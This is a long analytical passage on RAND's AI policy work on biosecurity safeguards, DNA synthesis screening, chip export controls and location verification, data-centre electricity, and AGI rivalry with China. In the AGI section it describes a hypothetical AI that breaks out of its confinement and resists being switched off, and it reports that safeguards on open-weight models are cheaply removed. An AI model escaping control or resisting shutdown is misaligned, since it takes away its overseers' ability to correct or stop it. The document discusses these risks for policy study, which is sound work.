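In a 2026 interview with RAND, Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads its work on AI and biology, said her team had studied open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The team also found that removing the safeguards that make the open-weight models refuse dangerous questions was trivial and cheap. Guerra gave no scores and did not name the models, so readers cannot tell from the interview alone how close the capabilities were or on which tasks.

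If the finding holds, the 2024 experiment is less reassuring. Some of its cells got little from their model because it refused to answer, and an attacker with a modified open-weight model would not face those refusals.

Guerra doubted that developers would ever make safeguards that nobody can remove, and noted that closed models are not tamper-proof either. Her team had therefore been looking for defences at other steps leading to an attack.

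### Nine layers of defence

In August 2026 Guerra and five colleagues published a strategy of nine safeguards against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to RAND (2026), they fall into four groups:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, through safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive systems.
- One expands the screening of customers and products for biological materials, such as synthetic DNA.
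- Two detect misuse, through real-time monitoring of how people use AI models and a system for sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
- Three deter attacks, through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and a rapid response to outbreaks.

The team chose this mixture because different measures work against different attackers. A lone person with little money may give up if they can't get the necessary materials or information. A state can make its own materials and train its own scientists, so access controls hardly affect it. But a state also weighs the risks and benefits of an attack. A rapid public health response makes the attack less likely to achieve its aim, and good attribution makes retaliation more likely. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) highlighted this treatment of public health preparedness as a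 form of deterrence.

A well-funded group that welcomes catastrophe, such as the doomsday cult in the 2024 scenarios, is harder to deal with because it would have no reason to fear retaliation and might have enough money to get round the access controls. Stopping such a group depends mostly on detecting it. According to the report's summary in Homeland Security Newswire, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, someone who questions several AI models and approaches several suppliers may look harmless to each of them, even if the overall pattern is alarming. No single company can see that pattern, so the report recommends a central system for pooling the signals.

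In a pooled system, companies would share information about what customers ask and buy, and most of those customers would be innocent scientists. Managed access to biological data has a similar drawback, since openness has helped research. Guerra told Axios that she favoured large new projects to produce biological data for curing diseases, with tighter access controls only on the data most vulnerable to misuse.

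Several of these ideas appeared in earlier RAND work. A September 2025 working paper, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025), gave priority to seven mitigations. The journal version, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), lists filters on biological design tools alongside disease surveillance, attribution and better enforcement of existing controls on materials. Two workshops with the organisation Helena followed. The proceedings of the first, *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), reported on mitigations for the main risks. According to RAND, 15 experts at the second workshop, in May 2026, turned those ideas into plans that policymakers could carry out.

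Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, suggested that each tool keep a cryptographically signed record of how a user arrived at a sequence. A DNA supplier could then check how an ordered sequence was designed, and any later change to the record would be detectable. The technology already exists in other fields. The harder problems are that nobody runs the shared infrastructure, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and few institutions have staff to review the records.

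### Protection without a vaccine

RAND has also prepared for the possibility that prevention will fail. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 RAND paper that found biology currently favours the attacker. Defenders had an advantage only in their access to tools and knowledge, and the paper predicted that cheaper biotechnology and AI would erode it.

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, which RAND described in the same newsletter as the index, examined how people could survive a catastrophic outbreak before any vaccine or drug was ready. It covered three kinds of pathogen: one that spreads very fast between people, one that spreads widely before symptoms appear, and one that multiplies in the environment and threatens animals and plants as well as people. For the first two, it recommended larger stockpiles of respirators and air-cleaning equipment, and networks that can detect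 unfamiliar organisms. It gave priority to workers who keep hospitals, water, power and transport running. For the third, it recommended more research on sealed safe zones where people could live for a long time.

These measures would also help in a natural pandemic or after a laboratory accident, so they are useful whether or not AI makes attacks easier.

### Why sceptics doubt the threat

Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons. Mouton's team cited a database that lists 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, about 0.017 per cent. (Their report gives the share as 0.0001 per cent, an arithmetical error.) The 36 attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, and the median was zero.

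Sceptics also doubt that a lack of information is what stops attackers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. Information causes harm only once somebody uses it to make and release something physical, and the paper found little research on how access to information leads to that. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) raises a similar doubt about AI-generated biological designs, which may not work when made and tested.

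Guerra accepts much of this. She told RAND that getting information from a model is "one small step" on a long path to an attack. But she thinks AI may help with more than information. In an October 2026 podcast (RAND, 2026), she said AI could make it easier to acquire a weapon, help someone get past the controls on materials, or help design a biological agent that doesn't exist in nature. Nobody can safely test the whole path from idea to attack, so researchers depend on partial tests like those of the AI agents and open-weight models.

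The historical record shows how rarely people succeeded without these tools, so it can't settle what happens when the tools improve. The small size of past attacks also doesn't limit the size of a future one. The August strategy addresses events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which has caused about seven million confirmed deaths. Guerra pointed out that the 1918 influenza pandemic, which no one designed, killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people.

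That reply justifies preparing for such an attack, but it does not show that AI has already made one likely. Guerra herself told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Her position is more cautious than the title of Brent and McKelvey's paper and fits the published evidence better.

### DNA screening under two presidents

Gene synthesis companies screen orders by comparing them with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking who is buying. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists synthesized poliovirus chemically and showed that the technology could be misused. For years afterwards, companies screened voluntarily.

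Biden's Executive Order 14110 led the White House science office (OSTP) to release its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. The framework made screening by suppliers a condition of federal funding for life-science research. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on biological research, which required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office. Trump had revoked Biden's order, but his own order renewed its funding condition, according to Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The new version of the framework was due on 1 August 2025, nine days after the Action Plan endorsed stricter screening.

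The replacement came 15 months late, and accounts differ about what applied to suppliers in the meantime. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, wrote in September 2026 that the administration had scrapped the 2024 framework. But *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram 2026) described a federal standard that was about to tighten on 13 October, although the promised guidance had still not appeared.

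Pressure for a law grew during the delay. In January 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA also signed it, although DNA suppliers would bear most of the burden.

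The White House issued the new national policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that NIST has verified, check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised. Violators can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

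The largest gap in the new US rules on synthetic DNA is that they do not cover buyers without federal money. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed further objections from an article in Science. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could still split an order into short pieces and buy them from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and that there are other ways to alter dangerous organisms. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to carry it out.

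On this subject, Trump's policy came closer to what Alstott had asked for in 2023 than Biden's order did. The new minimum length matches his example of 50 base pairs, while Biden's order set none. The match shows that a RAND recommendation from the Biden years could survive the change of president, though it doesn't prove that RAND influenced the new rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the rule's duties fall on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of biological design tools or AI models.

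### The same danger with different remedies

RAND's main reason for studying biological weapons, the danger of a deliberate attack that could cause mass deaths, stayed the same after January 2025. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the political momentum behind screening partly to rare bipartisan agreement on national security. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary for Time, opens with a 2023 White House briefing on AI-enabled pandemics and then cites the Action Plan as a sign that policymakers had taken note.

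The range of attackers RAND considered widened somewhat. The 2024 experiment concerned non-state groups, though some of them served a state's aims, while the August 2026 strategy covers everyone from lone individuals to state weapons programmes. The clearest reframing in RAND's biological work is in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026). It addresses a research agenda to the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, and discusses deterrence, "decision advantage" and competition between the United States and China. The August strategy, by contrast, warns that several safeguards lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

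The proposed remedies changed more. AI developers still have a large part in the August strategy, since five of its nine safeguards concern AI tools, their use or warnings that companies would share. But RAND's description of the nine includes no power like the one Alstott recommended in 2023, to hold back a release. Deterrence and sharing warning signs are now central, though neither was among Alstott's six recommendations. The theme therefore counts as reframed, mainly because its remedies changed.

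Several factors other than politics could explain this. Guerra brought a government view of the problem with her. She had worked on biodefence at the White House, and at the federal AI standards centre under both Biden and Trump, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Interest in deterrence was also growing outside RAND. A workshop report from CGSR (2026), the security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes renewed Pentagon interest in deterring biological attacks, with detection and attribution as central elements.

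Open-weight models are probably the most important cause. Alstott had argued for oversight before release because nobody can recall a published model. Guerra's team started from the same fact in 2026 but looked for safeguards later on the path to an attack. Capable open-weight models were already in circulation by then. Oversight of new releases would have come too late for those models, but it could still have applied to more capable ones. The Action Plan encouraged open-weight models and proposed no such oversight, so the change of administration explains the loss of this remedy better than the new interest in detection and deterrence.

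## Computing power, chip exports and electricity

A government can control compute through its suppliers, as it can synthetic DNA, by stopping shipments of chips. It has no similar way to recall a published algorithm. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, they use enough electricity to make a large data centre conspicuous, and experts who know the hardware can estimate how many operations they perform. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones.

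A government can use its control over computing power to oversee its own companies or to hold back a rival. It can also try to keep computing power in the country by making sure data centres have enough electricity. RAND has worked on all three.

### RAND's work up to January 2025

In 2024 Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and other RAND researchers wrote a working paper on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, which are chip features that let someone check or limit how the chip's owner uses it. According to its subtitle, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper seeks technical solutions that would exempt products from two export control categories, advanced chips and the computers containing them. If chips enforced limits on their own use, the government might not need to ban their export, so American companies could sell more of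 them.

One such mechanism is offline licensing, in which a chip slows itself down unless it regularly receives a signed permission, so a smuggled chip soon becomes useless. Baker, Kulp and colleagues later warned in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that whoever controls the permissions can also use them against the chip's owner.

The Biden administration's last big measure on chips was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it governed sales of the most powerful AI chips and storage of advanced model weights worldwide. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, most countries faced intermediate ones, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, faced the tightest.

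Lennart Heim, who studied compute at RAND, published an explanation of the rule six days before Trump took office. The paper is reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*. In it, Heim described compute as a point of leverage for shaping how AI spreads. He said the rule was meant to keep the United States and its partners in the lead while managing security risks and letting other countries benefit. American leadership was therefore already an aim of the policy RAND was explaining under Biden. Heim and the RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich also discussed chip smuggling and the new checks meant to prevent it on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast about the rule.

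RAND had also projected how much electricity AI would need. Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Heim assumed that the supply of AI chips would keep growing exponentially. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reports that AI data centres would then need 10 more gigawatts (GW) in 2025, more than Utah's total capacity, and 68 GW altogether by 2027. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites the same study as projecting up to 327 GW by 2030. That would be almost a fivefold rise in three years, and it would not happen if chip production slowed or companies stopped finding uses for the chips.

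Alongside the projection, RAND warned that if slow permitting and power shortages delayed projects, American companies might build abroad, which could weaken their competitive position and increase security risks. RAND was promoting the study in its newsletter by 11 February 2025, so the researchers must have done most of the work before the inauguration.

### One chip, two uses

Suppose an American company sells chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia, and US officials want to check that the chips are still there. Each chip holds a secret digital key. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the signal took at most two milliseconds each way. Light covers about 600 kilometres in that time, so the chip must be within about 600 kilometres of Singapore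 and can't be in mainland China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away.

A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the key and leave a cheap device in Malaysia to reply in the chip's place, so the method depends on how well the key is protected.

The same exchange could help verify a treaty limiting dangerous training runs. Two governments would agree to declare their large data centres, and the chips' replies would help show that no chips had gone missing. But 600 kilometres is too coarse to tell a declared data centre from a hidden one nearby, and knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing, so the treaty would need further checks. Verification would also have to work in both directions, because China would want proof that American chips had not gone to a secret site, and neither side would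 simply trust hardware that the other had designed.

| | Export rule | Treaty on training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | China gains military or AI capability from American chips | Someone trains a dangerous model in secret |
| Source | Smugglers and restricted buyers | Any party to the treaty, including the United States |
| Remedy | Keep chips out of certain places | Show that everyone is following the same rules |
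| Reader | The US Commerce Department and Congress | Governments that may be rivals |

Researchers have presented location reporting as useful for both export controls and international cooperation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a 2025 paper with a RAND co-author, says location reports could help chip owners prove that their hardware has not reached restricted buyers, and could help countries cooperate to keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) considered checks on where chips are, who is using them and what for, all of which the government could introduce in about a year. They designed these checks for export controls but noted that some could later help monitor an international agreement.

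The AI Action Plan took up only the first use. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported that Senator Tom Cotton was already citing the Plan's mention of location verification to support his Chip Security Act. Chip companies' trade groups called the bill burdensome, and members of a House committee were considering periodic checks instead of continuous ones. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would also have the Departments of Commerce and Defense look at stronger features, such as slowing a chip down remotely, which the government could require within two years.

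### Checking an agreement between rivals

RAND was also working on the second use. In July 2025, the month of the Action Plan, Baker's team, which included Kulp and Heim, published its working paper on verifying AI agreements. The researchers started from the possibility that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain or could escape human control. Even rivals might then want common limits, but a government won't hold back its own companies if it suspects the other side is cheating.

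Consider an agreement that every large model must pass a test for weapons risks before wide release. Governments would declare their large computing clusters and what they had run on them. A government could still break the agreement in four ways, and each calls for a different check:

- It gives a false account of how it trained a model. Inspectors re-run random pieces of the training on chips that both sides trust and compare the results.
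- It describes the model honestly, but the model breaks the rules. Inspectors run the agreed tests on it.
- It runs a secret project in a declared data centre. Power meters show whether the chips used more electricity than the declared work required.
- It builds a hidden data centre. Inspectors trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction to see whether any are missing.

The weakest check largely determines how well the whole arrangement works. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false accounts but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, a government that wants to cheat will hide a data centre.

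For this reason the paper proposes several overlapping methods. Features inside the chips would give the fullest view of what the chips compute, but chipmakers have a mixed record on security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. If researchers found a permanent flaw in four million AI chips, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices could instead record the data passing between chips or measure their power use. They could be added to existing hardware, but would give less precise results, and some would need engineering that nobody has yet done.

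Governments could also gather evidence from people by protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using their intelligence services. Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people take part. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. These methods need little new technology, so they could start soonest. They will be less useful if AI takes over much of the work or if a government restricts a secret project to a small, closely watched group.

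*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states could eventually build six layers of verification, three based on technology and three on people, but does not claim that they could do so now. The working paper had not been peer reviewed. Baker's team expected verification to buy time rather than prevent dangerous systems indefinitely, since better chips and algorithms keep reducing the resources needed for a given capability. Another paper from that summer, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), stressed that most existing chips lack sophisticated tracking features. It urged governments to start tracking these chips immediately and, where politically possible, to concentrate them in fewer data centres.

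### What happened to compute thresholds at home

The declarations in Baker's framework resemble the reports that Executive Order 14110 had required above its compute threshold. But inspectors would check the declarations, which would also include the model's weights, data and code, protected so that the inspectors could not copy them. According to the paper, verification would also help enforce domestic rules, but the paper does not recommend specific ones for the United States. RAND's 2025 study of security requirements had also treated compute-based tiers as one option for policymakers.

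Domestic oversight through compute thresholds therefore became less prominent among RAND's recommendations. In 2023 Alstott asked the Senate for binding requirements above 10²⁶ operations, but that request does not appear in either of the 2025 papers. RAND continued to develop the methods such oversight would need. CAST still lists compute as a research area, with the stated aim of finding ways to use it as a tool of AI policy.

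The revocation of Biden's order made it much harder to win support for thresholds, but the retreat from them had begun earlier. Baker and colleagues cite reporting from 2024 that technology lobbyists had turned Congace away from strict rules by arguing that these would hand America's lead to China. They had also begun their expert interviews by 2024, so the new administration is unlikely to have prompted their interest in international agreements. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective every year as algorithms improve, which was a technical reason for caution.

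### The dispute over selling chips to China

The government's position on exports changed more than RAND's did. At the start of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models that it said had cost a fraction of the usual amount, and some commentators concluded that the chip controls had backfired. RAND researchers instead called for more targeted controls and a better-equipped enforcement agency. In a commentary that RAND recommended to its newsletter readers, Pilz and Heim argued that the real change was that anyone could download DeepSeek's models.

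The Trump administration then rescinded the diffusion rule (Center for a New American Security, 2025). In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It reversed that decision three months later (Becher, *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*). In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell such chips to China if they gave the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. His first administration had argued for limiting China's technological development, and Fortune (2025) wrote that the deal turned export controls into something like a bargaining tool.

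Within days, RAND published *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), which called the deal an unusual arrangement that gave up leverage. A buyer keeps a chip for good, but if a Chinese company rents time on a chip in someone else's data centre, the owner still earns money and can end the service if relations worsen. The commentary argued that renting could permanently preserve the American advantage in chips.

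Supporters of chip sales to China think the United States will eventually lose its lead if it refuses to sell. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that if Chinese companies can't buy American chips, China will work harder to make its own, and will be a stronger competitor in AI once it can do without American suppliers. Supporters also argue that sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, bring in revenue, and help American companies become the world's preferred supplier.

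Whether the argument holds depends on what limits China's chip industry. If its manufacturers lack customers, American sales take business from them and may slow them down. If they lack the equipment to make enough advanced chips, they will sell everything they produce, and American sales add to China's total supply. China's leaders also have reasons to want a domestic industry however many chips Nvidia is allowed to sell. In the summer of 2025, Nvidia was struggling to increase its supply of H20s, and Tao Burga, quoted by Transformer, pointed out that more chips for China therefore meant fewer for the United States.

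Heim discussed the arguments on both sides in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. Renting chips also has difficulties, because a Chinese developer can train a model on a rented chip as well as on one it owns. The chip's owner would need to verify who the customer really was and what the customer was running, two of the checks that Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of the more powerful H200 to selected Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* described this as the latest swing in US export policy. Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* that Trump could still preserve America's lead.

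The size of that edge depends partly on volume. The rule issued in January 2026 caps shipments of each chip to China at half the number bought for use in the United States, according to CNAS (2026). Nvidia had sold an estimated two million H200s in total, some of them to other countries, so the cap for that chip was below one million. It was unlikely to rise much because American buyers had moved on to newer chips.

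The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found the government's aims unclear. The administration was allowing more chips into China while members of Congress were showing more interest in restricting China's remote access to chips in other countries. A complete ban on remote access would rule out the rental arrangement that RAND's commentary had proposed.

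RAND still warns that American chips could strengthen a rival, and it still proposes combining export restrictions with better ways of checking compliance. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2025 that verifying how buyers use chips could replace some country-wide bans and bring American companies more revenue. This commercial argument closely follows the purpose of the 2024 paper on chip mechanisms.

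The August commentary is good evidence that RAND was not adjusting its advice to please the White House, though it does not show that objecting took unusual courage. Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to Biden, also criticized the H20 decision, and Cotton, a Republican, wanted tighter enforcement. The commentary also accepted the administration's stated goal of American dominance and argued only that the deal would undermine it.

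### Finding power for data centres

RAND's energy research expanded the most. In *Expanding U.S. Net Available Power Capacity by 2030*, which RAND presented in its autumn 2025 newsletter, Ismael Arciniegas Rueda and six colleagues looked for ways to supply AI data centres within five years. They collected 66 barriers from published research and discussions with experts. They then kept those that the country could plausibly address by 2030 and on which the federal government could have a meaningful influence. That left 17, which they sorted into four groups. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) gives the estimated gain from dealing with each group:

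| Problem | Example of a solution | Possible gain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow permits | Use federal land and combine environmental reviews | 16–54 GW |
| Slow and costly connection to the grid | Let new plants use spare connection rights at existing sites | 65–130 GW |
| Underused power lines | Adjust a line's limit to the conditions at the time | 0–7 GW or slightly more |
| Too little supplementary generation | Let data centres switch to their own generators in an emergency | 11–106 GW |

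The report's headline range of 92 to 297 GW is the sum of the low figures and the sum of the high figures. The largest gain comes from grid connections. A solar farm, for example, has the right to send a set amount of power to the grid but uses little of that capacity after dark. A battery at the same site could use it in the evening without waiting years for its own connection.

The 297 GW total is uncertain because all four groups would have to achieve their best results by the same date. The researchers also stress that the barriers affect one another, since faster permits do little for a plant that is still waiting for a connection. Nearly half the gap between the two totals comes from supplementary generation, which depends on how many data centres take part and partly relieves the grid in emergencies without adding permanent power stations. RAND advises readers to treat the figures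 as ranges, not precise forecasts. Even 297 GW is less than the 327 GW in the earlier worldwide projection, although many of those data centres would be outside the United States. Other users would also want some of the new American supply.

In a September commentary, RAND (2025) estimated that delaying half the planned closures of gas and coal plants would make another 22 GW available, but warned planners to consider the effects on health and the environment. It also estimated that adding batteries to all solar and wind projects could provide up to 30 GW. Delaying closures suited an administration that supported coal and gas, but the battery proposal shows that RAND was not simply following the administration's preferences.

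RAND's language became more openly competitive. Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) answered a Department of Energy request for information with *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*. They judged the Rockport Plant in Indiana the most feasible single site, with an estimated 4.2 GW by 2030, and named two others that could become strong candidates with federal investment. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) then assessed 22 sites, 17 of them owned by the Department of Energy. The Stargate and Pantex sites in Texas and a national security campus in Kansas City ranked highest.

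Energy supply is also a continued theme, despite the new titles. The danger that a lack of power will drive American AI companies abroad was already in the projection from the start of 2025. RAND's advice became much more detailed, and its readers now included the department that could act on it. But the department does not seem to have commissioned the series, since RAND says it started the study of sites itself and paid for it with philanthropic gifts and its own income.

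More domestic electricity could also make AI easier to oversee. Baker and colleagues suggest using energy policy, along with export controls, to keep AI hardware in countries willing to cooperate on verification. The energy researchers did not develop this idea. The four priorities in their 2026 brief cover planning and permits, grid connections, better use of power lines, and emergency supply. None of them makes access to power depend on a company's safety or security measures.

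## AGI as a problem of rivalry with China

In its advice on chips and electricity, RAND assumed that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. Another group of its researchers asked what could go wrong while both countries try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. A race to AGI might start a war, give one country a crushing advantage, or keep the two governments from dealing with dangers they share.

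RAND launched this work under Biden, in December 2023, to ask how the US government should respond if AGI emerged, according to Mitre and Predd in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd both had a background in defence planning, according to their biographies in the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Mitre spent more than ten years at the Pentagon and was executive director of the first Trump administration's 2018 National Defense Strategy. Predd had run a RAND centre that studied technology and force planning for the Pentagon. Defence planners usually list the developments that could defeat a strategy and check whether it can cope with each, which doesn't require predicting the future.

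### Five problems on one list

Mitre and Predd published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* in February 2025. The next month Mitre (2025) presented the paper's argument to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, in testimony with the same title. He asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. He said that AGI was plausible and that its consequences would be large enough to justify planning for it, without claiming that it was certain or near.

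AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon", a capability that decides a conflict immediately. Mitre's example was a system so good at finding vulnerabilities in an enemy's cyberdefences that its first attack leaves the enemy unable to retaliate in cyberspace. Such a weapon could upset the military balance in important regions and speed up the race.

The balance of power might also change more slowly, through what Mitre called systemic shifts. Research he cited on past military innovations suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. AGI could change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, whether precise weapons beat numerous ones, and whether central command works better than local initiative. A country that adapted slowly could lose influence even if it had invented the technology.

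Mitre's next concern was that a model could act as a "malicious mentor" to people without expertise, explaining step by step how to make a dangerous weapon such as virulent malware. He accepted that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building one, which is also the sceptics' main point about AI and biological weapons. But he thought technical progress was lowering the practical barriers too, and that AI agents might carry out some of the tasks.

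The fourth item is artificial entities. An AGI might act so independently that governments would have to treat it as an actor in its own right. Mitre described one that programs well enough to break out of its confinement and operate across the internet. If its aims differ from what its designers intended, it may do unintended harm. In the extreme case, it resists being switched off, because that would stop it from pursuing its goals.

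Finally, the race itself could cause instability, because leaders act on what they believe a rival can do or will soon be able to do. If two governments each expect the other to gain a decisive advantage, they may build up arms or attack first, even if no AI system could deliver that advantage.

Alstott had treated AI-enabled terrorism as a reason to oversee developers. Mitre instead listed terrorism and loss of control of AI alongside changes in the military balance, as problems a national strategy has to cover. He suggested using the five problems to evaluate the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy. He did not propose new duties for AI developers, though a defence subcommittee would have been an unusual place to do so.

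### The case against a crash programme and a moratorium

In an interview RAND published in May 2025, Mitre said a sensible strategy should consider all five problems and "not over-optimize for any one".

Some people want the government to launch a crash programme to build AGI, like the Manhattan Project. Mitre said this makes perfect sense if the only aim is to stay ahead, but it might spur China to race too, increasing instability. Others want a moratorium on development until researchers are certain they can control the technology. That would deal with the danger of a rogue AI, but it might let China or another country pull ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon.

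His objection to a moratorium holds only if the United States stops alone. If China stopped too, and each country could check that the other had stopped, neither would pull ahead. Baker's team at RAND was studying how to make such checks possible and published its paper two months after the interview.

The objection to a crash programme depends on China having room to speed up. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), supports Mitre on this point. It found that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but was not yet the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. An American crash programme could lead Beijing to make it one.

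Mitre's own proposals were modest, and neither would restrict an AI company. One was that officials keep track of what the best models can do so that progress doesn't surprise them. The other was that military cyber operators experiment with those models.

### Planning for the worst and for the long run

RAND researchers then asked what a strategy for AGI should contain. On 31 July 2025, eight days after the AI Action Plan, RAND posted *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a Foreign Affairs essay by Chorev and Predd (2025). They noted that events had overturned the foreign policy of three presidents: the September 11 attacks under Bush, the Arab revolutions under Obama and Russia's invasion of Ukraine under Biden. In each case officials could see the trends but mostly failed to plan for their most difficult results. Chorev and Predd thought AI might force leaders to make decisions within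 the decade, perhaps within the current presidential term. They wanted officials to identify practical steps to reduce risks and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness".

In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) found the Action Plan incomplete as a strategy. The plan listed short- and medium-term steps to preserve American advantages in AI, but it was narrower than a strategy for a country that AI will transform. They described six archetypal strategies and looked for "no-regret" steps worth taking whichever strategy the country chose. They also warned that AI's effect on national power might take longer to appear than some enthusiasts claim.

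RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* proposed a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies and institutions, and rejected the idea of a sprint that ends when one country introduces AGI. The proposal follows from the research on adoption that Mitre had cited. In this view, the competition with China remains, but being first to a single breakthrough matters less.

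### Six routes to war

Mitre joined Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller and Lily Hoak in examining how AI might cause a war. Their article appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and RAND summarised the six pathways in its autumn 2025 newsletter:

- AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see an opportunity for aggression.
- Leaders fear that a rival will gain such an advantage and attack to prevent it.
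- AI reduces the human and material costs of war, so aggression looks cheaper.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders start a conflict abroad to deflect anger at home.
- A military AI system takes an unintended action, through an accident or loss of control.
- AI advisers give leaders false or very hawkish advice.

The four researchers thought these pathways were unlikely to lead directly to a major war because nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, and institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures limit the remaining risk.

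Deterrence is the best restraint on the first three pathways. A state with better weapons and fewer casualties would still risk destruction if it attacked a nuclear power. The habit of managing crises makes leaders less likely to start a war to distract an angry public. Human oversight helps most against accidents and bad advice, but it may be the least reliable of the three restraints, because governments that fear falling behind have a reason to give AI more authority and check it less.

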